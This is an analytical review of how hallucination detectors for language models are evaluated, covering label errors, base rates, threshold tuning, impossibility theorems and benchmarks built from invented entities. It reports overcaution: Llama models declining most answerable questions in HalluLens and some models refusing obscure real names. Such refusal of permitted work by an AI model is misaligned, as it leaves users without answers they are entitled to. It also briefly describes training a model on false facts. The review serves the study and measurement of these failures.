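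Planting errors in a text lets evaluators count exactly how many a method misses. Yeh and colleagues avoided planted errors because a model that alters true sentences can produce unrealistic mistakes. Planted errors are more useful for checking other labels, as in the audit below.

### An audit of labels from web search

Obeso and colleagues checked the labels from Claude 4 Sonnet's web searches by having a person search for evidence on 50 random spans without seeing Claude's verdicts. The person reached the same verdict as Claude on 84% of the spans. With only 50 spans, the 95% confidence interval is about 71% to 92%, which means Claude's error rate would be about 8% to 29% if the person was always right.

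On the reworded Wikipedia passages, the labelling pipeline caught 80.6% of the planted errors, but it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities it marked in unaltered text. Natural text may be harder to label, since facts from Wikipedia are easy to look up.

Finally, they had the stronger Claude Opus 4 relabel 224 answers. With the new labels, the probe's AUC rose from 0.910 to 0.923 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.933 to 0.941 on Llama 3.3 70B, so the results don't depend much on which of the two models does the labelling. But both labelling models come from Anthropic, so they may make the same mistakes, such as rejecting a real person they can't find online.

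### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a test contains 1,000 entities, 200 of them fabricated. The labels are right for all 200, but they also mark 15.8% of the 800 genuine entities as fabricated. That adds 126 wrong labels, so only 61% of the 326 "fabricated" labels are correct. A perfect detector would give those 126 entities low scores, and the test would count them as misses.

If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the detector's scores, the measured AUC is:

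measured AUC = 0.5 + (true AUC − 0.5) × (*u* − *v*)

*u* is the share of entities labelled fabricated that are fabricated, and *v* is the share of entities labelled genuine that are fabricated. In the example, *u* is 0.61 and *v* is 0, so a perfect detector would score only 0.81.

Obeso and colleagues' best probe scored 0.90 on the 70B model's long answers, which is above that limit. The test text may have contained a larger share of fabricated entities than the example did. If 40% of the entities were fabricated, the limit would be about 0.90. The pipeline may also have made fewer mistakes on this text than on the Wikipedia passages.

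A more worrying explanation is that the probe learned the labels' mistakes, such as marking real but obscure people as fabricated. The same pipeline labelled the test data, so repeating those mistakes would count as correct. Mistakes shared by the training and test labels can therefore raise the measured score, whereas random labelling mistakes lower it.

The test leaves out errors that the pipeline never marked, so the probe's recall of 72% covers only the errors that the pipeline found. If the pipeline missed 19.4% of errors, as it did with the planted ones, the probe's recall over all errors could be between 58% and 78%, depending on how many of the unmarked errors the probe caught.

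### Labels from word overlap

The crudest way to use a reference text is to count shared words. Many studies of question answering use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appear in the same order in both the answer and the reference, then combines word-level precision and recall into an F1 score. Studies commonly label an answer as hallucinated if its F1 is below 0.3.

Suppose the question is where the cellist Ilse Varnholt comes from, and the reference answer is "Utrecht". The answer "Ilse Varnholt comes from Utrecht" has a precision of 1/5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.33, so it passes. "Ilse Varnholt is a Dutch cellist from Utrecht" is just as correct, but its F1 is 0.22, so the rule labels it as hallucinated.

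In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) compared the ROUGE rule and a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, with human judgements on 200 answers by Mistral 7B. The judge had the reference answers. The sample was difficult and deliberately included cases where the two methods disagreed. Both methods caught 95.7% of the hallucinations, but only 40.1% of ROUGE's flags were correct, compared with 73.6% of the judge's.

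The researchers then tested several detectors twice, once with each set of labels. The table gives AUCs for Mistral 7B's answers to NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries.

| Detector | Evidence | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | Meanings of sampled answers | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| EigenScore | Activations across sampled answers | 0.873 | 0.669 |
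| eRank | Spread of activations | 0.925 | 0.678 |

Janiak and colleagues report that perplexity's AUC fell by 45.9%, but they divide the fall by the lower AUC. Relative to the original AUC, the fall is about 31%, which still removes about three-quarters of perplexity's lead over guessing. The best of the four scores also changed, from eRank under ROUGE to semantic entropy under the judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, the average AUC of semantic entropy over three question sets rose slightly, from 0.751 to 0.760.

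Answer length explains part of the difference. ROUGE penalises long answers, so a detector whose scores rise with length will agree with ROUGE even if those scores are unrelated to truth. For Mistral, EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.89. When the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers up to four times, the measured AUC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964, although the factual content stayed the same.

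Answer length is also somewhat informative, since wrong answers tended to be longer. In tests with judge labels and five worked examples in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUC of 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.694 for EigenScore. If a detector doesn't clearly outperform answer length, there is only weak evidence that it detects fabrication.

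In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues tested six groups of hallucination metrics on text from 37 models and found that the metrics' results often differed from human judgments.

### When "not in the reference" becomes "false"

A judge model that reads the reference handles different wording better, but it still needs a rule for details the reference doesn't mention. Valjakka and colleagues tested seven judges with two rules. Under the first, any claim the reference doesn't support is a hallucination. Under the second, a claim is a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference or is specific and false.

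The table shows results for 300 answers by Mistral 7B, of which the human annotator had marked 153 as hallucinated.

| Judge | Rule | Genuine answers flagged | Hallucinated answers missed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Not supported | 144 | 0 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | False | 40 | 17 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | Not supported | 117 | 2 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5-mini | False | 32 | 24 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not supported | 28 | 18 | 0.69 |
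| Claude Opus 4.7 | False | 24 | 20 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 8B | Not supported | 65 | 43 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | False | 2 | 117 | 0.22 |

Under the "not supported" rule, GPT-5.4 labelled 297 of the 300 answers as hallucinated. This was consistent with the instruction, because the references were very short and most answers added details that weren't in them. When the researchers removed these details, the share of genuine answers flagged under this rule fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 was much more lenient with the same prompt, so using a powerful judge doesn't guarantee that answers will be labelled as a researcher intends. Llama 3 8B missed most of the hallucinations under the "false" rule.

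The same question applies to the only large set of labels for single triples among these studies. To test their fact-level detector, Sawczyn and colleagues had GPT-4o decide whether the subjects' Wikipedia biographies supported each of 5,488 triples from biographies written by GPT-3. GPT-4o labelled 3,705 of the triples (67.5%) as hallucinated.

One triple about the goalkeeper Kenan Hasagić gives his league as the Bosnian Premier League. His Wikipedia biography says he played for Željezničar, a club in that league, but doesn't name the league. A strict judge could therefore label the triple as hallucinated.

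Such mistakes could make a detector based on sample agreement look better than it is. The detector gives a high fabrication score to a true but minor detail that the other samples omit. If the short Wikipedia biography omits it too, the detail is labeled "hallucinated", and the detector's error is counted as a correct detection.

Sawczyn and colleagues report no human check of these labels. They cite the study by Janiak and colleagues as evidence that judge models are reliable, but that study tested a smaller model on whole answers to short questions. A person could check a few hundred of the triples in several days, which would show how large the problem is.

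### From the test set to real use

Even with perfect labels, precision on a test set applies only to text with the same base rate. If a share *b* of items is fabricated, a detector with recall *r* that flags a share *f* of genuine items has:

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The table applies this to Obeso and colleagues' best probe, with 72% recall and 10% false alarms, and to Hussain and colleagues' mental health classifier. The classifier's precision of 0.767 and recall of 0.673 on balanced data imply that it flags about 20.4% of genuine replies. Each row assumes 10,000 entities for the probe or 10,000 replies for the classifier.

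| Detector | Base rate | Fabrications caught | Genuine items flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 50% | 3,600 | 500 | 88% |
| Probe | 15% | 1,080 | 850 | 56% |
| Probe | 2% | 144 | 980 | 13% |
| Classifier | 50% | 3,365 | 1,022 | 77% |
| Classifier | 1.97% | 133 | 2,004 | 6% |

The 15% rate comes from Yeh and colleagues' ChatGPT biographies, and 1.97% is the natural rate in the mental health data. At 1.97%, a reviewer would read about 15 genuine replies for every hallucinated one the classifier found. At a base rate of 2%, the probe would have to cut its false alarm rate from 10% to about 1.5%, without losing recall, for half of its flags to be right.

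These figures assume that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same when the text changes, but they may not. Base rates also vary with the task. The three small models in Valjakka and colleagues' study hallucinated on 30% of trivia questions and 72% of questions that required combining several facts.

Labelling mistakes matter most when fabrications are rare. If 2% of entities are fabricated and the labels wrongly mark 15.8% of the genuine ones as fabricated, the measured hallucination rate will be about 17%, and nearly nine in ten of the entities marked as fabricated will be genuine. Researchers therefore can't use automatic labels of this quality to measure how a detector performs at a natural rate of 2%, unless people review the items marked as fabricated.

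### Thresholds chosen on the test data

A threshold chosen to fit the test data will usually do somewhat worse on new text. Valjakka and colleagues measured this for two simple ways of comparing an answer with a reference. They set thresholds using all the answers, and also using two-thirds of the answers and testing on the rest. Kappa was up to 0.07 lower when they tested on the held-out answers, and in one case it was no lower.

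The loss is small when only one number has to be chosen, but it can grow with every extra setting, so the six settings that Fang and colleagues apparently tuned on test data are a concern. A threshold chosen for one model may also not work as well for another. The best ROUGE-L threshold was about 0.07 for answers by Llama and Gemma, but 0.03 for Mistral's longer answers.

Sawczyn and colleagues warn against tuning thresholds on their two datasets, yet they took their threshold for triples from one of them. Two-thirds of those triples were labelled "hallucinated", which favours a low threshold. The same threshold would probably work poorly on text that is mostly true.

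The probe's recall of 72% at 10% false alarms has a milder version of this problem, because the threshold that gives exactly 10% comes from the test set. A service would have to set its threshold on earlier text, so its false-alarm rate on new text could be higher or lower than 10%.

### Entities, sentences and whole replies

Scores for entities, sentences and replies aren't comparable, even when they come from the same text. In the GPT-3 biographies, 95% of the passages, 73% of the sentences and 67.5% of the triples count as hallucinated. A detector that flagged everything would get an F1 of 0.97 for passages, 0.84 for sentences and 0.81 for triples.

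False alarms add up over a long reply. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of real entities and its mistakes are independent, it would flag at least one entity in 88% of fully accurate replies that name 20. That might be acceptable for a service that highlights doubtful names, but not for one that blocks any flagged reply.

Human labels for single relations would help, but Sawczyn and colleagues found no suitable dataset for long text. More recent benchmarks don't fill this gap. Valjakka and colleagues label whole answers. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, built a benchmark for answers based on retrieved documents, so the task isn't reference-free. They also point out that existing benchmarks don't include realistic labelling mistakes for testing how well detectors cope with them.

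### Old models and famous subjects

Much of the test text comes from models that few people still use. GPT-3 wrote the biographies in the main test of sample agreement. Sawczyn and colleagues' second dataset contains answers from Llama 2 and an early version of GPT-3.5. That version of GPT-3.5 was no longer available when they generated the extra samples, so they used a later one. Some disagreement between the original answers and the samples may therefore come from the change of model.

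Results on text from older models may not apply to current models, which probably make fewer errors, and on more obscure subjects. For sample agreement, the old results may be too optimistic, since Tan and colleagues found that larger models repeat a larger share of their mistakes.

The choice of subjects also matters. Obeso and colleagues took their legal prompts from Wikipedia's list of landmark US court decisions because models often declined to answer questions about less famous cases. Their biography prompts were about notable people, and they removed refusals. The resulting answers are very different from a brief in a state murder appeal, like the one with the invented Officer Amarillo.

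Their prompts also asked for "as many specific details and examples as possible". This produces many entities to label, but probably also more fabrications than ordinary questions do. The medical test excluded multi-turn conversations and non-English questions, so the probe's good result there applies only to single questions in English.

### What a sound validation report contains

A validation report should let readers estimate how the detector would perform on their own text. For that, it needs to include:

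- the definition behind the labels, including how they treat claims that nobody could confirm
- the labels' error rates in both directions, based on a human check of a random sample
- separate results for fabricated entities, false relations, and real but obscure entities
- recall and the false-alarm rate at a threshold chosen on other data, with raw counts
- the base rate of the test set, and the precision expected at the rates likely in real use
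- results for flagging everything and for answer length on the same items
- results on text from a recent model and on a subject missing from the training data

None of the studies discussed here includes all of this. Obeso and colleagues come closest, because they audited their labels and tested their probes on other models and tasks. The most important omission is separate results for false relations.

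The test set also has to be large enough to give precise estimates. To measure a recall of about 72% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, researchers need about 310 fabricated items. To measure a false-alarm rate of 1.5% to within half a percentage point, they need about 2,300 genuine ones. Entities from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, so the samples should be larger than these figures.

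At a base rate of 2%, a random sample would need about 15,500 entities to include 310 fabricated ones. Measuring recall on text chosen for its many fabrications, and false alarms on a random sample of ordinary text, would take less labeling. People would need to check every entity in the ordinary sample that is flagged by the detector or labeled as fabricated, plus a random selection of the rest.

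## What cannot be settled without a source

Some fabrications look just like facts that the model never learned, so a score built from the model alone can't reliably separate the two. Better labels and larger test sets would show more precisely how well a detector works, but they wouldn't supply the missing facts.

### Facts that leave no trace

The argument has three steps:

1. Some true facts leave no trace in a model.
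2. An invented fact of the same form leaves no trace either.
3. A detector without a source has only the text and the model to go on, so it has no basis for scoring the two facts differently.

It is hard to establish that even a Polish village with forty inhabitants is absent from a model's training data, because the data may include a list of place names. For this reason, *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses synthetic names instead of obscure real ones. The names follow the letter patterns of real places, drugs and diseases, and the researchers remove any that appear in a database or a web search.

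The argument also requires the invented name to look like a real one. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested this on four Polish language models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The names were of athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure but real and 42 invented names in each category. The obscure "cities" included small villages. For each name, Brzezinka gave the model a question such as "Who is X?" and measured how widely its activations were spread across neurons before it answered.

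This measure separated famous names from invented ones with an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00, but obscure real names from invented ones with an AUC of only 0.65 to 0.82. Even the lower range overstates the signal, because Brzezinka reported the best layer for each comparison. When the labels in the famous-versus-invented test were shuffled, choosing the best layer still gave an AUC of about 0.70 in one trial out of twenty.

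A trained probe did better, separating obscure real athletes from invented ones with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.91. The model may still have retained information about some of the real athletes, or the probe may have learned stylistic differences between the real and invented names. Those differences might not help detect names that a language model invents, since those names may follow other patterns.

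A model can't tell a real organisation founded after its training ended from an invented one with a similar name and purpose, because neither can have left a trace in the training data unless someone announced the real one in advance. A date in the text can at least reveal the problem. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) describes training examples for two kinds of invented event. If the event falls within the period the training data covers, the model should answer that it has no record of it. If the event is later, the model should answer that it can't know whether it happened.

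An unfamiliar name is more likely to be invented if the model wrote the text from memory, because it could name a real village it had learned nothing about only by luck. Unfamiliarity is weaker evidence of invention when names come from elsewhere, such as a user's documents or a web search, or when the judge model knows less than the writer. In the New Mexico brief, for example, a judge model without the case materials may recognise neither the real Danny Stanton nor the invented Officer Amarillo.

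The argument is also compatible with good average scores. Suppose a model recognises 80% of genuine entities and no fabricated ones, and can't rank the names it doesn't recognise. Its AUC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, the same as the best probe achieved on long answers. But if 20 of 1,000 entities are fabricated, the model will fail to recognise those 20 and 196 genuine ones, so about 91% of the names it doesn't recognise will be genuine.

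### What the impossibility theorem proves

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove a different kind of limit. They describe detection as a game with a list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it. An adversary chooses the actual world and the statements that a language model can output. The adversary then reveals true statements one at a time, in any order, but must eventually reveal every one.

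After each statement, the detector can check finitely many other statements to see which worlds contain them and whether the language model can output them. It then guesses whether the model's output includes anything false. The detector succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on. It must succeed for every world, every language model and every order of statements.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector given only true statements can find fabrications exactly when it could also identify the actual world among the possible ones. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that very few collections of possible worlds allow this identification. A true statement rules out every world that lacks it, but no number of true statements can rule out a world that contains all of them plus some false ones. A working detector could rule out such a world by treating its statements as a model's output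 and finding the false ones. It could therefore identify the actual world, which is usually impossible.

The paper gives the example of a collection in which each world consists of the multiples of one number, and wrongly states that no detector works for it. The greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far identifies the world as soon as its smallest number appears. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem.

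No detector works for the following collection of possible worlds, in which villages are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the first world only village 1 exists, in the second only villages 1 and 2, and so on, and in one further world every village exists. The language model can name any village.

The adversary repeats "village 1 exists" until the detector guesses that the model hallucinates. The detector must eventually guess this, because village 1 may be the only one that exists. The adversary then repeats "village 2 exists" until the detector makes the same guess, and continues forever. Every village exists, so the model never hallucinates, but the detector has wrongly flagged it infinitely many times.

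Detection becomes possible if the detector also receives false examples labelled as false. In this version of the game, the adversary must eventually present every statement, true or false, with a correct label. The detector only has to check whether the model can output any of the statements labelled false so far. Any falsehood the model can produce will eventually be among them.

Karbasi and colleagues conclude that detection requires labelled errors, and they cite training with human feedback as a practical parallel. But the detector in their proof only looks statements up in a growing list, which is in effect a source, and never generalises from one false statement to another. The proof is therefore weak evidence that a detector trained on a few thousand labelled entities will recognise new fabrications.

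The game also assumes error-free examples, unlimited computation and statements that are all clearly true or false. Karbasi and colleagues argue that detection should be even harder without these simplifications. However, by their standard, a detector fails if it never settles on the right verdict about the model's whole output, even if it judges 99.9% of individual statements correctly. The theorem therefore implies nothing about average accuracy or AUC.

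They leave open whether a detector could determine if the share of false outputs exceeds some threshold. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) have since studied error rates in a related framework, but for generating text, not detecting errors.

The theorem also doesn't rule out checking a finite list of names. A detector can label each name fabricated until it appears among the true examples. The game assumes that every true statement eventually appears, so the detector ends up right about the whole list. That assumption doesn't hold in practice, where training ends before the forty-person village appears.

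### From classification errors to generation errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, connect a model's fabrications to its ability to tell valid statements from errors. They define a test called Is-It-Valid, in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are errors chosen at random. The model classifies a statement as valid if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. For a base model, which has only learned to predict text, they prove that:

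generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid responses. The term δ measures miscalibration at the threshold. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as valid and how often those statements really occur. Training a model to predict text tends to make δ small.

For example, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". If the model misclassifies 20% of the test items and δ is 0.02, its generation error rate is at least 0.40 − 2/364 − 0.02, or about 37%.

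In the proof, errors and valid statements each make up half of the test, so twice the misclassification rate is the share of errors above the threshold plus the share of valid statements below it. Each error above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so the model generates these errors at least as often as their share of all errors. If valid statements often fall below the threshold, a calibrated model must give everything below it a total probability close to the share of valid statements there. Those valid statements can contribute at most |V|/|E| to that total, so the rest goes to errors.

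The same lack of knowledge can therefore make a model fabricate and make its probabilities useless for detecting the fabrication. The inequality doesn't limit other detectors, such as a judge model that has learned more. The test also uses random errors, while a detector has to find errors that a model actually writes, which are probably harder to detect because the model assigned them high probability.

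Facts seen only once in training help estimate how much a model hasn't learned. Suppose the training data mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, another person's three times, and two other people's once each. Two of the ten mentions, or 20%, are singletons. The next mention has about a 20% chance of concerning someone new, by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. The model may have memorised both singletons, but they still indicate how many other birthdays it has never seen.

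Kalai and colleagues prove that, for facts without a pattern, the error rate is very likely to be at least:

singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With a singleton rate of 20%, N = 100 million training examples and δ = 0, the bound is about 18%. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the bound, without prompts or "I don't know" answers, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

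These bounds don't make hallucination inevitable for finished chatbots. A program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it isn't a calibrated model of its training text. Developers can train a model to abstain, though Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing.

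### Tests with things that don't exist

Several benchmarks measure how often models accept invented names. In *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), some of these names combine parts of real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, while language models invented others for businesses, events and products. The benchmark also includes 5,000 questions with answers in Wikipedia, to measure how often models decline to answer when they shouldn't.

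| Model | Accepted an invented entity | Declined an answerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.9% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 36.9% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 4.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.4% | 7.8% |

The Llama models avoid accepting most invented names, but they also decline most answerable questions. Declining a question doesn't always mean rejecting the entity, since a model may recognise the entity and not know the answer. Acceptance rates also depend on how researchers invent the names. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the mixed names but only 19% of those that language models made up.

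These models date from 2024. Jung and Gonen (2026) tested newer models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, in *PhantomBench*. They recombined parts of real names into 62,411 terms and entities, such as "Delta Air train crash", and kept only those with no exact match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. The table shows how often models treated an invented entity as real, depending on the question.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When was it? | Where was it? |
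|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 31.7% | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.7% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 21.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0% | 30.8% | 14.3% | 27.7% |

Most models did much better when the question didn't presume that the entity exists, so a judge model should probably rate whether an entity exists before rating any relation involving it. Newer models aren't consistently better. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted more invented entities than 3.5 Flash on every question. Some answers to "What is it?" may be reasonable guesses from the words in the name, since human raters found the invented entities less specific than rare real ones.

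Jung and Gonen also found that the models that accepted the fewest invented names tended to abstain more on common real names. Across 64 combinations of model, question and dataset, abstention rates on invented names correlated at 0.78 with those on rare real names, but only at 0.31 with those on common ones. This is what one would expect if the models had learned little about either rare or invented names.

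Brzezinka found a similar pattern in Google's Gemma 4 12B. The model declined all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the 42 obscure real ones and 7 of the 42 famous ones. A detector that counted these refusals as signs of fabrication would flag more obscure real athletes than invented ones.

Models did much better in other recent tests. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), a model completed a sentence stating whether an entity was "real" or "fictional". On average, it gave "real" a probability of 0.946 for real entities and 0.008 for invented ones. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B misjudged five of 156 candidate entities, and four of those five were made up. But the real entities in that test included Marie Curie and Mount Everest, so we can infer little from the result about how the model would judge an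 obscure person, such as a village schoolteacher.

A single score can also hide which kind of mistake a model makes. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, the gap between the average probabilities for real and invented entities fell from 0.938 to 0.620 after one method of training the model on false facts. Its confidence in real entities didn't fall, so the gap shrank only because the model became more confident in invented ones.

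### Answering "unknown" and looking things up

A detector can accept the names it recognises, reject claims it has good reason to think false, and mark the rest "unknown" for a person or a search engine to check. I think this is the best reply to the argument from unknown facts, because the argument then affects only the items that need checking anyway.

 It works only if the detector can tell which names it doesn't recognise.

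Brzezinka's measure seems suited to choosing which names to look up, because it separated famous athletes from obscure real ones with an AUC of 0.97 to 1.00. It can't determine which names exist. In the earlier example with 1,000 entities, looking up the 216 unfamiliar names would catch all 20 fabrications and avoid 784 searches. The reduction would probably be smaller in practice, because many names are neither famous nor obscure. Brzezinka didn't test a complete system that includes the lookup.

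Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule for benchmarks that a detector could also use to decide when to answer "unknown". A right answer gets 1 point, "I don't know" gets 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. If a detector gives a name a 70% chance of being genuine, accepting it has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2, so the detector should send the name to be looked up. At t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point and the expected score is 0.4, so the detector should accept the name.

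Routing fails when a detector is confident and wrong. Even under lenient grading, the largest of Brzezinka's Polish models described only 33 of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts. A check for familiar names would accept all 42 without a lookup, including athletes for whom the model invented championships. A check based on agreement between samples would also accept errors that the model repeats across samples.

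News events can cause the opposite mistake, where a model rejects something true. In January 2026, hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, *Wired* tested several chatbots on the news. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web so why don't they*. The event came after ChatGPT's training, so it should have searched. Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Perplexity also got it wrong, while Claude and Google's chatbot didn't.

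*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a study of which names models recognise, found that some models often answer "unknown" for little-known names, while others always produce a confident biography. Even an answer that declines can contain fabrications. Jung and Gonen found false claims about related subjects in 11 of the 64 such answers they inspected. A fixed "unknown" label would avoid this problem.

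Looking a name up can also preserve correct answers that abstaining would lose. Llama 3.3 70B lost more than half of its correct answers when a probe interrupted it. Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helps commercial chatbots decline questions about invented names, but they give no figures. They expect search to help less with rare terms and in languages other than English. Some medical and security services can't send their text to a search engine.

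The lookup also has to use a source that would contain the name if it were real. For Officer Amarillo, that source is the trial transcript, because a web search might find nothing even about a real police officer who testified.
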